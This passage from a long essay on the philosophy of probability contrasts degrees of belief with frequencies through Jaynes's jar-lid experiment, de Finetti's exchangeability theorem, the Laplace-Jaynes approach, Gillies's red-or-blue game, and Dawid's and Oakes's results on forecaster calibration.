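| Probability of heads after seeing one head | 1/2 | 0.505 | 2/3 |
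| Pairwise term | 0 | 1/400 | 1/12 |
| Standard deviation of the frequency in 10,000 tosses | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.289 |
| Probability that the frequency is within 0.01 of 1/2 | 0.956 | almost 0 | 0.020 |

Anna, Ben and Laplace would accept and refuse the same bets on a single toss. But they would put different values on a ticket that pays 1.00 if the frequency of heads in 10,000 tosses is within 0.01 of 1/2. Anna should pay up to 0.95 for it, Ben about 0.02 and Laplace practically nothing. So someone who believes in heads to degree 1/2 does not always expect about half the tosses to be heads. Anna does, because she also believes that she would learn nothing about any toss from the others.

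The standard deviation in Laplace's column is misleading on its own. It is much smaller than Ben's, yet Laplace is more certain than Ben that the frequency will not be near 1/2. He expects it to be close to either 0.45 or 0.55, so he is almost sure that it will not be near the average of those two values.

One person can therefore coherently hold both drinkers' opinions about the biased coin, giving heads on the first toss a probability of 1/2 while denying that half the tosses will be heads.

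### What one trial teaches about another

Ben's tosses do not affect each other, but for him they are not independent, because a head on one toss is evidence that the coin favours heads. The pairwise term measures this evidence.

Jaynes makes the point with an urn that contains one red ball and one white ball. Before seeing any draws, someone gives the first a probability of 1/2 of being red. If they then learn that the second was red, they become certain that the first was white. The second draw cannot have influenced the first, which came before it, but learning its result counts just as much as learning the result of an earlier draw would.

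In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes gives a less obvious example, about events such as the clicks of a radiation counter. Suppose a person knows that the clicks come at an average rate of ten an hour, and that clicks in one period are no guide to those in another. They should expect five in the first half-hour. If they then learn that there were only four in the whole hour, they should expect two of those to have come in the first half. The rate of ten no longer matters for this estimate, even though it is the physical cause of the clicks.

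### Assigned and measured

*Repetitive experiments* (2012), the chapter on probability and frequency in Jaynes's book, opens by quoting Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist who defended the belief reading when most statisticians rejected it. Jeffreys wrote that "no probability, direct, prior, or posterior, is simply a frequency."

For Jaynes, a probability is something a person assigns to represent what they know, or calculates from other probabilities they have assigned. A frequency is a fact about the world, which people can measure after the trials but only estimate before then. He therefore thought it was confused to speak of "estimating a probability".

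Jaynes liked to separate probability from frequency by changing what a person knows. Suppose that before ten trials the probability of at least eight successes is 0.46. If the first six trials bring only three successes, eight are no longer possible, and the probability falls to 0. Jaynes expects a conventional statistician to reply that the 0.46 described only long-run frequencies, not these ten trials. He agrees that it is true of long-run frequencies, but objects that people nearly always want to know about the case in front of them.

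The example is a weaker objection to the frequency reading than he suggests. A frequentist can also count only the sets of ten that begin with three successes in six, and among those the frequency of eight or more successes is 0. The belief reading has a clearer advantage when there is no suitable set of cases to count, as with a person's opinion about a coin that nobody has tossed.

### Tossing a jar lid

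Many frequentists think that a coin or a die has its own probability, which its frequencies reveal. The statistician Harald Cramér wrote in 1946 that the probabilities of a die's faces are "physical constants of the particular die", like its size and weight. The chapter draft *Physics of "Random Experiments"* (1994), also part of Jaynes's book, argues that this view contradicts mechanics.

A coin in flight keeps its angular momentum, which points in a fixed direction however wildly the coin seems to tumble. Anyone looking from that direction would see the same face throughout the flight. A thrower can get heads every time by giving the coin a twist that puts heads on that side and catching it on a flat palm held at right angles to that direction. The angle and speed can vary from toss to toss, so a spectator would struggle to notice the trick. Adding weight to one side of the coin changes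 which point follows the smooth arc of the throw but not how the coin tumbles, so it has no effect on the result.

The mechanics are harder when the coin bounces, so Jaynes did an experiment. His "biased coin" was the metal lid of a pickle jar, about 2.6 inches across, with its centre of gravity 0.12 inches from its geometrical centre. He called the inside of the lid "heads". After ten practice throws by each method, he tossed it about six feet up and let it land on a linoleum floor.

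| Method | Tosses | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Thrown so that heads stays uppermost in flight | 100 | 99 |
| Thrown so that tails stays uppermost in flight | 50 | 0 |
| Made to spin on its edge before falling | 100 | 0 |
| Made to turn over and over as it bounces | 100 | 54 |

One would expect the lid to land more often with its centre of gravity low, which means heads. When it spun on its edge, it landed tails every time, as the laws of rigid bodies predict. In the last row the bias had no visible effect, since 54 heads is well within normal variation for a fair coin.

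One man tossed one lid, and he was trying to produce these results. But the differences are much too large to be luck, and they refute the idea that the frequency of heads is a property of the lid alone. *Physics of "Random Experiments"* concludes that a large majority of heads does not show that a coin is biased, because the method of tossing may have favoured heads. Equal numbers of heads and tails do not show that it is fair either.

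A frequentist can respond that the probability belongs to the coin and the tossing method together. The philosopher Karl Popper held this view, and von Mises would have regarded the four rows as four collectives. Jaynes replied that the result obviously depends on the whole arrangement, and called this a truism. But a frequentist who accepts it can still answer the jar lid example, because each method can have its own stable frequency.

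It is harder to say how closely one has to describe the method. If "the same method" meant exactly the same position, speed and spin, then by the laws of mechanics every toss would land the same way and the frequency would be 0 or 1. If it allows some variation, the frequency depends on which variations occur and how often. The draft chapter similarly argues that anyone who believes in a "fair" toss ought to be able to say how high the toss must be, since six inches is presumably too low.

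A commenter on *Probability is in the Mind* explains Jaynes's picture of an ordinary coin toss using a map of all the ways the coin can leave the hand. Points that lead to heads are black, and points that lead to tails are white. The colours alternate so finely that any region we could pick out by ordinary measurement contains a great deal of both. For someone who knows only that the toss lies in a given region, the probability of heads is the fraction of that region that is black.

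This picture also gives a physical reason for stable frequencies. If a careless thrower's tosses are scattered fairly evenly over a region that is half black, about half of them will land heads, even though no two tosses are the same. The shade is a fact about mechanics that a frequentist can accept, but it matches the frequency of heads only if the tosses really are scattered that way, which Jaynes deliberately avoided in his own tosses.

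### Assumptions from outside

Anna's forecast of 0.956 depends on her belief that each toss has a probability of 1/2 and that the tosses are independent. A frequentist can object that both are physical assumptions that don't come from the rules for coherent belief, since Ben obeys the same rules and gets 0.020. Presumably Anna believes them because people have tossed many coins and found about half heads and no useful patterns. If so, the derivation only recovers a frequency that she had already assumed.

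The objection is right about the rules. Cramér made the same point about frequentist mathematics when he wrote that we cannot get the numerical values of a die's probabilities from the axioms. Frequentists need outside assumptions as much as Bayesians do, and Spanos thinks the important work is testing those assumptions. The derivation therefore shows only that if a person has certain beliefs about single trials and about what they would learn from each, they must have a certain belief about the frequency.

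Jaynes argued that someone who draws a ball from an urn, puts it back and draws again should, in theory, take account of where the ball landed, how the urn was shaken and how the hand went in. Nobody can do this, so we shake the urn and declare the draws independent. He described this "randomization" as "deliberately throwing away relevant information when it becomes too complicated for us to handle". He accepted this shortcut as long as people remember that it is one. In his view, the laws of large numbers are true of the mathematical model, and how well the model fits the urn is a separate question.

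Over many trials, a small error in the assumption of independence adds up, just as a small error in p does. Suppose we draw from the bag of ten chips and put each chip back after drawing it, but a chip that has just gone in is slightly easier to find. Drawing a red chip then raises the probability of red on the next draw from 0.60 to, say, 0.65, and drawing a blue one lowers it to 0.55. On the second draw, the probability of red is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.61, and it soon settles at about 0.611. In 10,000 draws, someone who assumes independence will expect 6,000 red chips, give or take 49, but the correct expected number is about 6,111.

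The objection is weaker where it calls independence a *physical* assumption. Ben's tosses have no physical influence on each other, yet he cannot treat them as independent. The reverse can happen too. Jaynes points out that one could write a hundred computer programs in which a complicated rule fixes the time of each event from the times of the earlier ones, but the output still matches the long-run frequencies for independent events. Someone who did not know the rule would have almost no chance of discovering it from the data, and could reasonably treat the events as independent. Anna needs to believe that she would learn nothing about one toss from another, and she can believe this only if she is already sure of the coin's bias.

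A frequentist would say instead that Ben's tosses are independent, each with the same fixed probability of heads, and that Ben does not know this probability.

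## Can an unknown frequentist probability be replaced by degrees of belief?

A strict Bayesian cannot say, as a frequentist would, that Ben's coin has an unknown probability of heads. If probabilities are degrees of belief, this would be a degree of belief that Ben has without knowing it. But Ben knows that his degree of belief in heads is 1/2, and he is ignorant only about the coin. The unknown probability cannot be somebody else's degree of belief either. Schwarz (2025) points out in *De Finetti's Gambit* that this would turn most of science into a branch of psychology.

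Bayesian statisticians nevertheless routinely write about an unknown probability θ, give it a prior and revise that prior as data come in. Some probabilities also look like facts about objects. Donald Gillies (2000), in *The subjective theory*, gives the examples of a carefully balanced die that has shown each face about equally often and an atom of a particular uranium isotope, whose probability of decaying within a year looks as objective as its mass. Ramsey responded by accepting two concepts of probability for different circumstances.

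De Finetti wanted only one kind of probability, degree of belief. In a 1974 preface, quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he wrote that probabilistic reasoning "merely stems from our being uncertain about something". He therefore had to explain what people are doing when they seem to estimate an unknown probability, and he did so in *Foresight* (1992), the English version of a 1937 essay.

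### Exchangeable beliefs

A person's beliefs about a series of trials are exchangeable if the person gives every ordering of the same outcomes the same probability. For three tosses with two heads, HHT, HTH and THH are equally probable. The probability of a sequence of tosses depends only on how many heads it contains. De Finetti called such events "equivalent", and the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet suggested the name "exchangeable".

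Exchangeability is a condition on beliefs, and it is weaker than independence. Suppose someone draws without replacement from the bag of six red and four blue chips. The probability of red, red, blue is 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 = 1/6, and the probability of blue, red, red is 4/10 × 6/9 × 5/8, which is also 1/6. The draws are exchangeable but not independent, because each one changes the probabilities for the next. Anna, Ben and Laplace all have exchangeable beliefs about their coins, but only Anna considers the tosses independent.

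Galavotti says in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti* that exchangeability "fills the gap" between frequency and degree of belief. The simplest illustration uses a finite number of trials. Suppose someone has exchangeable beliefs about N tosses and learns that a fraction f of them landed heads, but not which ones. For that person, all the arrangements with that many heads are equally probable, and any given toss is a head in a fraction f of them. With two heads in four tosses, for example, the arrangements are HHTT, HTHT, HTTH, THHT, THTH and TTHH, and the first toss is a head in three of the six. So the person's degree of belief that a given toss landed heads must be f.

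This supplies the missing link between the share of red chips in the bag and the degree of belief in drawing one. If someone knows that six of the ten chips are red, and their beliefs about the ten draws are exchangeable, they must believe to degree 0.6 that the first chip drawn will be red. The argument does not involve chances or an infinite series. It does require judging the draws to be exchangeable, and a person who thinks that red chips tend to lie at the bottom of the bag can reasonably refuse to do so.

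### The representation theorem

De Finetti extended this argument from one toss to several. Schwarz gives a version of the proof that follows Diaconis and the mathematician David Freedman. Once someone knows how many of N tosses landed heads, their beliefs about the first n tosses are the same as for drawing n balls, without putting them back, from an urn of N balls with that many marked "heads". If half the balls say "heads", the probability of two heads in the first two draws depends on the size of the urn:

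| Balls in the urn | Probability of two heads |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5/10 × 4/9 = 0.2222 |
| 100 | 50/100 × 49/99 = 0.2475 |
| 10,000 | 0.24997 |
| No limit | 0.25 |

As the urn gets larger, removing the balls already drawn makes less difference, and the draws come closer to being independent. If the share of heads is θ, the probability of a particular sequence of n tosses with k heads approaches θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, the value a frequentist would calculate for independent tosses with probability θ of heads.

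The person doesn't know the share of heads in advance, so they have to average over its possible values, weighting each by how strongly they believe in it. If their beliefs are exchangeable however long the series gets, N can grow without limit, and the weights settle into a single distribution, μ. This gives de Finetti's theorem:

P(a particular sequence with k heads in n tosses) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ μ(dθ).

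The integral is the weighted average of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over θ from 0 to 1. Every infinite exchangeable series of yes/no trials is a mixture of independent series in this way, and only one μ fits a given set of exchangeable beliefs. Conversely, any choice of μ produces exchangeable beliefs.

Someone who believed that the coin had a fixed, unknown probability of heads would write exactly this formula, calling θ the probability and μ the prior for it. De Finetti derived the same formula from beliefs about tosses alone. In his version, θ is the limiting relative frequency of heads, and μ represents the person's degrees of belief about what that frequency will be. Anna puts all her weight on 1/2, Laplace puts half of his on 9/20 and half on 11/20, and Ben spreads his evenly from 0 to 1.

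Hypothetical frequentists had to assume that the relative frequency has a limit. A person with exchangeable beliefs doesn't have to assume this separately, because those beliefs already commit them to being certain of it. (De Finetti rejected countable additivity, so for him it is safer to say that they must be nearly certain that the frequencies in two very long runs will be close.) Their certainty doesn't guarantee that the coin's actual frequencies will converge.

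### Learning from the tosses

The person uses Bayes' theorem to learn from data. After k heads in n tosses, they multiply the weight on each value of θ by θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ and then rescale the weights so they add up to 1. This shifts weight toward values of θ near the observed frequency, k/n.

For Ben, the result is simple. His uniform prior gives every number of heads in n tosses the probability 1/(n + 1). Let C(n, k) be the number of orders in which k heads can turn up. Because his beliefs are exchangeable, these orders share the probability equally, so a particular sequence with k heads has probability 1/[(n + 1) × C(n, k)]. If the next toss lands heads, the result is a sequence of n + 1 tosses with k + 1 heads, which has probability 1/[(n + 2) × C(n + 1, k + 1)]. The probability of heads on the next toss is the longer sequence's probability divided by the shorter one's:

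[(n + 1) × C(n, k)] / [(n + 2) × C(n + 1, k + 1)] = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

The last step uses C(n + 1, k + 1) = (n + 1)/(k + 1) × C(n, k). The result, (k + 1)/(n + 2), is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives 1/2 before any tosses, 2/3 after one head, and 8/12 after seven heads in ten tosses. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses it gives 701/1002, or 0.6996, so Ben's degree of belief is almost the same as the observed frequency.

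The rule depends on the uniform prior. Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk (2007), in *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction*, compare someone who is confident that a coin is ordinary with someone who suspects that it always lands the same way. They draw the first person's prior as proportional to θ²⁰(1 − θ)²⁰, which peaks at 1/2. The second person's prior rises steeply at 0 and 1. Both start with a degree of belief of 1/2 in heads, but one head raises the first person's to 22/43 (0.51) and the second's to 41/42 (0.98).

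The formula can hold even where no fixed probability exists. Pólya's urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. After k reds in n draws, the urn contains k + 1 red balls among n + 2, so the probability of red on the next draw is (k + 1)/(n + 2), exactly as for Ben. The draws are exchangeable, so by de Finetti's theorem they have the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias a machine has picked at random. Yet the urn has no constant bias, and anyone who keeps count knows its contents at every stage.

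### One white ball and one black ball

The theorem requires an endless series. Suppose an urn contains one white ball and one black ball, and someone draws both in turn. White then black has probability 1/2, and so does black then white, so the two draws are exchangeable. But they are not a mixture of independent draws. In such a mixture, the probability of two whites is the average of θ², which can be 0 only if all the weight is on θ = 0. The probability of two blacks can be 0 only if all the weight is on θ = 1, and no μ satisfies both conditions.

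These beliefs also cannot be extended to a longer exchangeable series. If a third draw were exchangeable with the first two, every pair of draws would have to differ in colour, which is impossible with only two colours.

The formula still works if we allow negative weights. For example, a fair coin can have a weight of 2, and a two-headed and a two-tailed coin a weight of −1/2 each. The weights add up to 1, and the probability of two heads is 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0, as required. Jay Kerns and Gábor Székely showed that such weights can represent any finite exchangeable series. But nobody can believe something to degree −1/2 or 2, so this does not save de Finetti's interpretation.

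For tosses that are part of a long exchangeable series, the error is small. Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1980 that if n yes/no trials belong to an exchangeable series of length N, some mixture of independent series gives every event concerning those trials a probability within 2n/N of the person's own. For ten tosses of a coin that somebody could toss 10,000 times, the bound is 0.002. For the two balls, n and N are both 2, so the bound is 2, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

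*Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2025) shows that the gap can be much wider if the trials have more than two possible outcomes. Suppose someone draws balls numbered 1 to 7 at random from a bag, one at a time, until it is empty. The draws are exchangeable and are certain to give seven different numbers. In seven independent trials with the same probabilities, the probability of seven different numbers is at most 7!/7⁷, or about 0.006. A statistician testing at the 1% level would therefore reject independence, even though the results are consistent with exchangeability.

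Kolmogorov objected to infinite series because nobody ever observes one. Vovk replies that de Finetti's theorem still applies if nobody fixes the number of trials in advance. The person then has beliefs about a series that could always continue, and these beliefs only have to be exchangeable at every length. This suits coins and dice better than the four engines of one aircraft. Someone could imagine extra trials that will never take place, but Porta Mana and colleagues object that a person who knows there can be only four trials would then be reasoning from an assumption they know is false.

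### What is the unknown quantity?

De Finetti avoids an unknown probability by reading θ as a frequency in a long or endless series, which makes it a fact about the world that people could in principle bet on. But few people can list their degrees of belief for every possible sequence of tosses, so in practice a Bayesian chooses μ and derives the rest from it. Porta Mana and colleagues find it disconcerting that de Finetti's followers must nearly always start from a function that they officially regard as a mathematical device.

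#### Jaynes's A_p

Jaynes used a special proposition, A_p, for the unknown quantity. It belongs to some ordinary statement A, such as "the next toss will be heads", and it has a single defining property. Whatever other evidence E a person has, their probability for A, given A_p, is p:

P(A | A_p and E) = p.

The person spreads their belief over the propositions A_p for all values of p. Their probability for A is then the average of p, as Ben's degree of belief in heads is the average of θ. The forum post *The Ap Distribution* illustrates this with two coins, one known to be fair and one known to always land on the same side, though nobody knows which side. For the fair coin, all the belief is on p = 1/2, and for the other, half is on p = 0 and half on p = 1. One toss reveals which side the second coin always lands on, but doesn't change the belief about p for the fair coin.

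Unlike de Finetti's θ, A_p does not need a series of trials. For example, Jaynes gave the statement that there was once life on Mars a probability of about 1/2, the same as heads for an honest penny. Five tails in a row would not change his mind about the penny, but a single new fact about Mars could change his probability completely. On his account, belief about the penny is concentrated near p = 1/2, while belief about Mars is spread out.

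It is hard to say what would make A_p true. If E could be any evidence, it could include the fact that the coin landed heads, and then the probability of heads would be 1 whatever p was. So the defining property must cover only some kinds of evidence, such as the results of other tosses. *The Ap Distribution* suggests that A_p stands for an infinite amount of evidence that would lead the person to assign probability p. This interpretation describes the person's future opinion, not the penny or Mars.

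#### Circumstances

Porta Mana and colleagues prefer to replace these propositions with ordinary facts. Jaynes himself had written that he was only labelling hypotheses by the probabilities they lead to, and that he was not introducing a probability of a probability. On their "Laplace-Jaynes approach", a person lists the possible circumstances in which the trials take place. For a coin, these might be that it has two heads, that it has two tails, or that it is ordinary and the tosser knows no tricks. The list must meet four conditions:

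1. The person is certain that exactly one circumstance holds, and merely hearing that a toss will take place does not change their opinion about which.
2. If they knew the circumstance, the results of other tosses would not affect their probability for this one.
3. The same circumstance leads to the same probability on every toss.
4. The circumstance is the same for every toss.

The formula for a mixture follows from these conditions, with the weights now equal to the person's degrees of belief in the circumstances. The sum can group all circumstances that lead to the same probability. For instance, "θ = 1" would mean "the coin has two heads, or the tosser is skilled at getting heads, or ...". So an unknown probability of heads is an unknown circumstance, and p is the degree of belief someone would have if they knew the circumstance.

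This approach works for four trials as well as for four million, and it gives scientists something to investigate. Porta Mana and colleagues discuss an experiment that measured how fast small particles move when shaken. One theory of the particles' collisions fitted the observed speeds well, so it became the most plausible circumstance. The experimenters then tested that theory further and rejected it. Someone with only exchangeable beliefs about the speeds would have stopped once they could predict the next measurement.

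The drawback of the Laplace-Jaynes approach is that condition 2 assumes independence given the circumstance, whereas de Finetti's theorem derives independence given θ from a symmetry. The approach therefore doesn't cover an urn with one white and one black ball, because someone who knows exactly what the urn contains still learns the color of the second ball from the first draw. Condition 4 is also demanding. Jaynes's jar lid landed differently depending on how he threw it, so the circumstance would have to describe a whole way of throwing that stays the same from toss to toss.

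### The game of red or blue

Gillies thinks that de Finetti covertly reintroduced objective probability through exchangeability, and he uses a game to argue this. A fair coin decides whether a counter starts at 0 or −1. At each go, somebody tosses the coin again, adding 1 to the counter for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. The go is blue if the counter is then at 0 or above, and red otherwise. An observer sees only the colours.

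Each go is blue with probability 1/2, but the colours come in long runs. If the counter has reached 30, the next 30 goes are certain to be blue. In half of all long games, one colour takes up more than 85% of the goes.

The probability of a sequence also depends on the order of its colours. After a blue, the counter always enters the red zone at −1, and it can leave only from −1, so a completed run of reds after a blue always has an odd length. Blue, red, red, blue is therefore impossible, although blue, blue, red, red has a probability of 1/32.

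Suppose a Bayesian who knows nothing about the counter has exchangeable beliefs with a uniform prior. After 800 blues followed by 200 reds, the rule of succession gives red a probability of 201/1002, or about 0.2, on the next trial. But red is certain, because 200 is even.

An objectivist would guess that the goes were independent, test this against the record and soon give it up. The Bayesian will never make such a correction, because beliefs that start out exchangeable stay exchangeable after any amount of conditioning. However many long runs occur, the order of the colours will not affect this person's predictions. Gillies concludes that exchangeable beliefs are reasonable only if one already has grounds for thinking that the trials are objectively independent, yet de Finetti claimed to have made the notion of objective independence unnecessary.

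Gillies's claim is too strong as a general claim about exchangeability. Draws from the bag of chips and from Pólya's urn are not objectively independent, yet anyone who understands the set-up ought to have exchangeable beliefs about them. His claim is more plausible for coins and dice, where nobody would treat the order as irrelevant if they suspected that one result influenced the next.

He is also right that the assumption is strong. Vovk proves that for infinite series, exchangeability and independence with an unknown fixed probability have the same testable content. Any result that counts as evidence against one at a given level, such as 1%, counts equally against the other. So de Finetti's assumption, though it is about beliefs, is as bold as the frequentist's.

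The Bayesian's mistake in the game was to be completely sure that order did not matter. Brian Skyrms and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey recommend weaker symmetries for people who are less sure. One of these is Markov exchangeability, which makes two sequences equally probable if they begin with the same result and contain the same number of each type of transition from one result to the next. This handles trials where each result depends only on the one before, such as a weather record in which wet days tend to follow wet days. But it fails for the game. The sequences blue-red-blue-red-red and blue-red-red-blue-red both begin with blue and contain the same transitions, but the second is impossible because it has exactly two reds between blues.

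### Alternating heads and tails

Schwarz doubts that rational people's beliefs have any of these symmetries. In the blog post *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries*, he imagines that the first 20 tosses alternate perfectly, HTHTHT and so on. Most people would expect heads next, but they would expect nothing in particular after THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT, which has the same number of heads in a jumbled order. Exchangeability requires these two sequences to be equally probable. If they were, the alternating sequence followed by heads would be more probable than the jumbled one followed by heads. But exchangeability requires these longer sequences to be equally probable too, because they also have the same number of heads. So most people's beliefs are not exchangeable.

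He then suggests a repair. The person lists finitely many simple patterns, gives each some prior probability, and assigns the rest to the possibility that the series follows none of them. Conditional on that possibility, de Finetti's formula applies again, because a mixture of the usual sort gives each infinite pattern probability 0, so excluding a few of them does not affect the formula. The person is then undecided between several patterns and a range of values of θ.

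A small prior for the pattern is enough. Suppose someone believes to degree 1/10,000 that the tosses will alternate for ever, starting with heads, and otherwise considers the coin fair. The probability that a fair coin alternates like this for 20 tosses is about one in a million. By Bayes' theorem, after seeing 20 such tosses, the person should be about 99% sure of the pattern. The same remedy would work in the game of red or blue for anyone who had given some prior weight to long runs.

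Gillies could answer that a frequentist's test can give evidence against independence before anyone has thought of an alternative, while this Bayesian must specify the alternatives in advance. That is an advantage for the frequentist. Bayesians can reconsider their priors when the data look odd, and many do, but revising them this way is not conditioning.

*De Finetti's Gambit* offers a different defence, based on the limits of human minds. Fifty tosses have 2⁵⁰ possible results, more than a quadrillion, and nobody could store a separate degree of belief for each. A distribution over θ is far easier to store and update, since it can take as few as two numbers, one of which increases by 1 after each toss. Schwarz conjectures that the brain does something like this. If so, people's beliefs have roughly the symmetry that de Finetti needed, although an ideal reasoner's might not. It would also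 explain why chances seem real, since the mind would represent the world as if it contained them.

This is a conjecture about psychology, and Schwarz reports no experiments. It also changes de Finetti's argument, which started from beliefs about tosses and derived beliefs about θ. If Schwarz is right, people have beliefs about θ from the start, and, as he says, we no longer need the theorem to explain where these beliefs come from.

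### Why hold exchangeable beliefs without believing in chance?

Good suspected that nobody would accept exchangeability "unless one already had the notion of physical probability" and of approximate independence at the back of one's mind. Porta Mana and colleagues partly agree, because people usually have reasons for treating trials alike. But they think the reasons can be ordinary facts, such as that the same person tosses the same coin each time. Ignorance can also be a reason. Someone about to empty a bag of marbles without knowing how they are arranged has no reason to expect the reds early rather than late.

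*Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni, 2025) also uses the example of an urn. A person who thinks red, blue, red is as likely as blue, red, red will learn from the draws as if discovering a true chance, without having to assume that the urn has one. A commenter on the post adds that whether beliefs are exchangeable in this way always depends on what the person knows. Most people have exchangeable beliefs about coin tosses, but they might not if they had been told only that some device was printing Hs and Ts, or if they knew exactly how each toss left the hand.

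Another commenter objects that chance could exist both in the mind and in the world, so even a complete account of the first would not rule out the second. Herrmann agrees that the theorem does not rule out real chances, and thinks it only makes them unnecessary for ordinary statistical reasoning. He considers it good evidence against real chances for a face-down playing card, but thinks the question remains open in quantum mechanics, where some theories treat chance as basic and others do not.

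Schwarz thinks that de Finetti also explains why we can learn about the chance of heads from the results of tosses, which believers in chance find difficult to explain. Schwarz imagines God creating a world by setting a dial for the chance of heads and then choosing how each toss lands. Unless the dial is at 0 or 1, any setting is compatible with any results, so it is puzzling that anyone can learn about the dial from the results. De Finetti's account avoids this puzzle because it treats a belief about the chance as only a pattern in someone's beliefs about the results.

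Diaconis and Skyrms say that if we dispense with objective chance, "nothing is lost". Schwarz considers this an exaggeration, because a strict follower of de Finetti has no beliefs about chances and so cannot say that radium has a half-life. Schwarz prefers what Skyrms calls a pragmatic reduction, in which people still speak and think about chances, but their beliefs about results determine their beliefs about chances. Someone can then consistently say that the half-life of radium-227 is 42 seconds, that it would be the same if nobody believed it, and that everyone might be wrong about it.

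Schwarz admits that, on this view, two scientists with very different priors could look at the same decays and reach very different half-lives, such as 42 seconds and 42 years. Each would call the other mistaken, yet both could be coherent on de Finetti's principles. Schwarz replies that only very strange priors could leave them so far apart after so much evidence, and he suggests treating such priors as irrational. This requires a standard of rationality beyond coherence, which de Finetti did not recognise.

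## Do frequencies derived from beliefs have to match the frequencies in the world?

Anna and Ben can each work out what frequency of heads to expect from their beliefs about single tosses, but this doesn't guarantee that the coin will land as they expect. In a comment published with Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Joseph Kadane imagined a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent, and anyone who holds them must also be sure that half of all days will be rainy. In most places, at least one of the daily predictions will turn out to be wrong within a few days.

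Kadane's person pays no attention to the results, though, and one might hope for more from a forecaster who learns from them.

### A forecaster who sees the results

American weather forecasters announce a probability of rain for the next day. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. According to Dawid, experienced weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated. Calibration alone doesn't show much skill, since someone who announced the average yearly frequency of rain every day would also be calibrated.

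Dawid asked what a coherent forecaster should believe about her own calibration. Each day she gives a probability of rain for the next day, and she sees the outcome before she forecasts again. Dawid did not assume that the days are independent, exchangeable or even alike. Her "miss" on a given day is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus her forecast. A simple version of the argument has three steps.

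1. Her forecast is her probability of rain after taking in everything she knows. So the miss she expects tomorrow is 0, whatever has happened up to now.
2. When she makes a later forecast, she already knows each earlier miss, so it is a fixed number. A fixed number times a miss with expectation 0 has expectation 0, so the pairwise terms in the variance of her average miss all vanish.
3. The expected square of one miss is forecast × (1 − forecast), which is never more than 1/4. Her average miss over n days therefore has a variance of at most 1/(4n).

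By Chebyshev's inequality, she must believe to degree 0.99 or more that the share of rainy days over 10,000 days will be within 0.05 of her average forecast. Dawid's theorem is stronger and implies that she must give probability 1 to the gap between the share and the average forecast shrinking to 0 as the number of days grows.

The theorem also holds for any infinite selection of days, provided the rule for including a day uses only what she knew the day before. Von Mises allowed gamblers the same kind of rule when he defined a collective. One such rule selects the days to which she gave about a 30% chance of rain, so she must be certain that it will rain on about 30% of them. Another selects the days that follow a rainy day.

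Ben's case shows why it matters that she sees the results. If he had to announce all 10,000 forecasts before the first toss, he would say 1/2 each time, and he would believe to degree only 0.020 that the frequency of heads would be within 0.01 of that. If he can see each toss before forecasting the next, he will use the rule of succession, and his forecasts will follow the observed frequency of heads, whatever it is. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) generalize this contrast in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. A coherent person who knows all the earlier outcomes always expects to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, a person who regards some events as exchangeable expects to be calibrated on them only if they also regard the events as independent.

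### Certain of passing the test

Dawid considered his theorem a problem for coherence. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. By her own beliefs, the successive results are like tosses of a fair coin. Now suppose the maximum exceeds her figure on 80 of the first 100 days, an outcome to which she gave a probability of less than one in a billion. Most people would conclude that she is bad at guessing temperatures. But if she is coherent and keeps conditioning, she will still say that the next result is a fair toss.

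A coherent forecaster also cannot use her past record to correct a probability she has just reached, because she has already taken that record into account. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the many days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain. If she now arrives at 30% again, changing it to 20% would mean giving two probabilities to the same event on the same evidence.

Dawid thought it irrational for forecasters to be certain of their own calibration when few real forecasters are perfectly calibrated. He recommended that a forecaster treat her own probabilities as tentatively as she would a computer program for medical diagnosis, and revise or replace them if an event she had named in advance as almost impossible happened. He admitted that this method is close to classical significance testing, is incoherent, and is not guaranteed to improve forecasts.

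Kadane accepted the theorem but rejected the moral drawn from it. Someone with a complete set of coherent beliefs has already decided how to respond to every possible run of weather, every new meteorological theory and every poor forecasting record, so they would have no reason to change their mind when one of those things happened. As Kadane also said, no human being could plan this completely, so the certainty in the theorem applies only to an ideal reasoner. A real forecaster who sees 80 results out of 100 go the same way has learned that she never had the beliefs the theorem describes, or that they were bad ones. In either case she should reconsider her beliefs, and conditioning does not tell her how.

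### Weather that defeats the forecaster

Dawid wondered whether some set of beliefs might be calibrated whatever happened, which would remove the conflict. The statistician David Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that there is no such set. In his example, the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 1/2 or less, the chance of rain is the forecast plus 1/2. If the forecast is above 1/2, the chance is 1 minus the forecast. A forecast of 0.3 therefore makes the chance of rain 0.8, and a forecast of 0.7 makes it 0.3. The chance never equals the forecast. If the forecaster says 0.3 on an endless series of days, it will almost certainly rain on about 80% of them.

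A sequence that defeats a given forecaster can be quite ordinary, so it could occur even though real weather does not respond to forecasts. Suppose it snows exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, and the forecaster is Ben, using the rule of succession. He starts with 1/2, so the first day is dry. He then says 1/3, and it snows. With one snowy day in two he says 2/4, and it stays dry. He says 2/5, and it snows. The weather alternates between dry and snowy. His overall record looks excellent, because his average forecast and the frequency of snow both approach 1/2, but it snows on every day when his forecast is below 1/2 and on none of the others.

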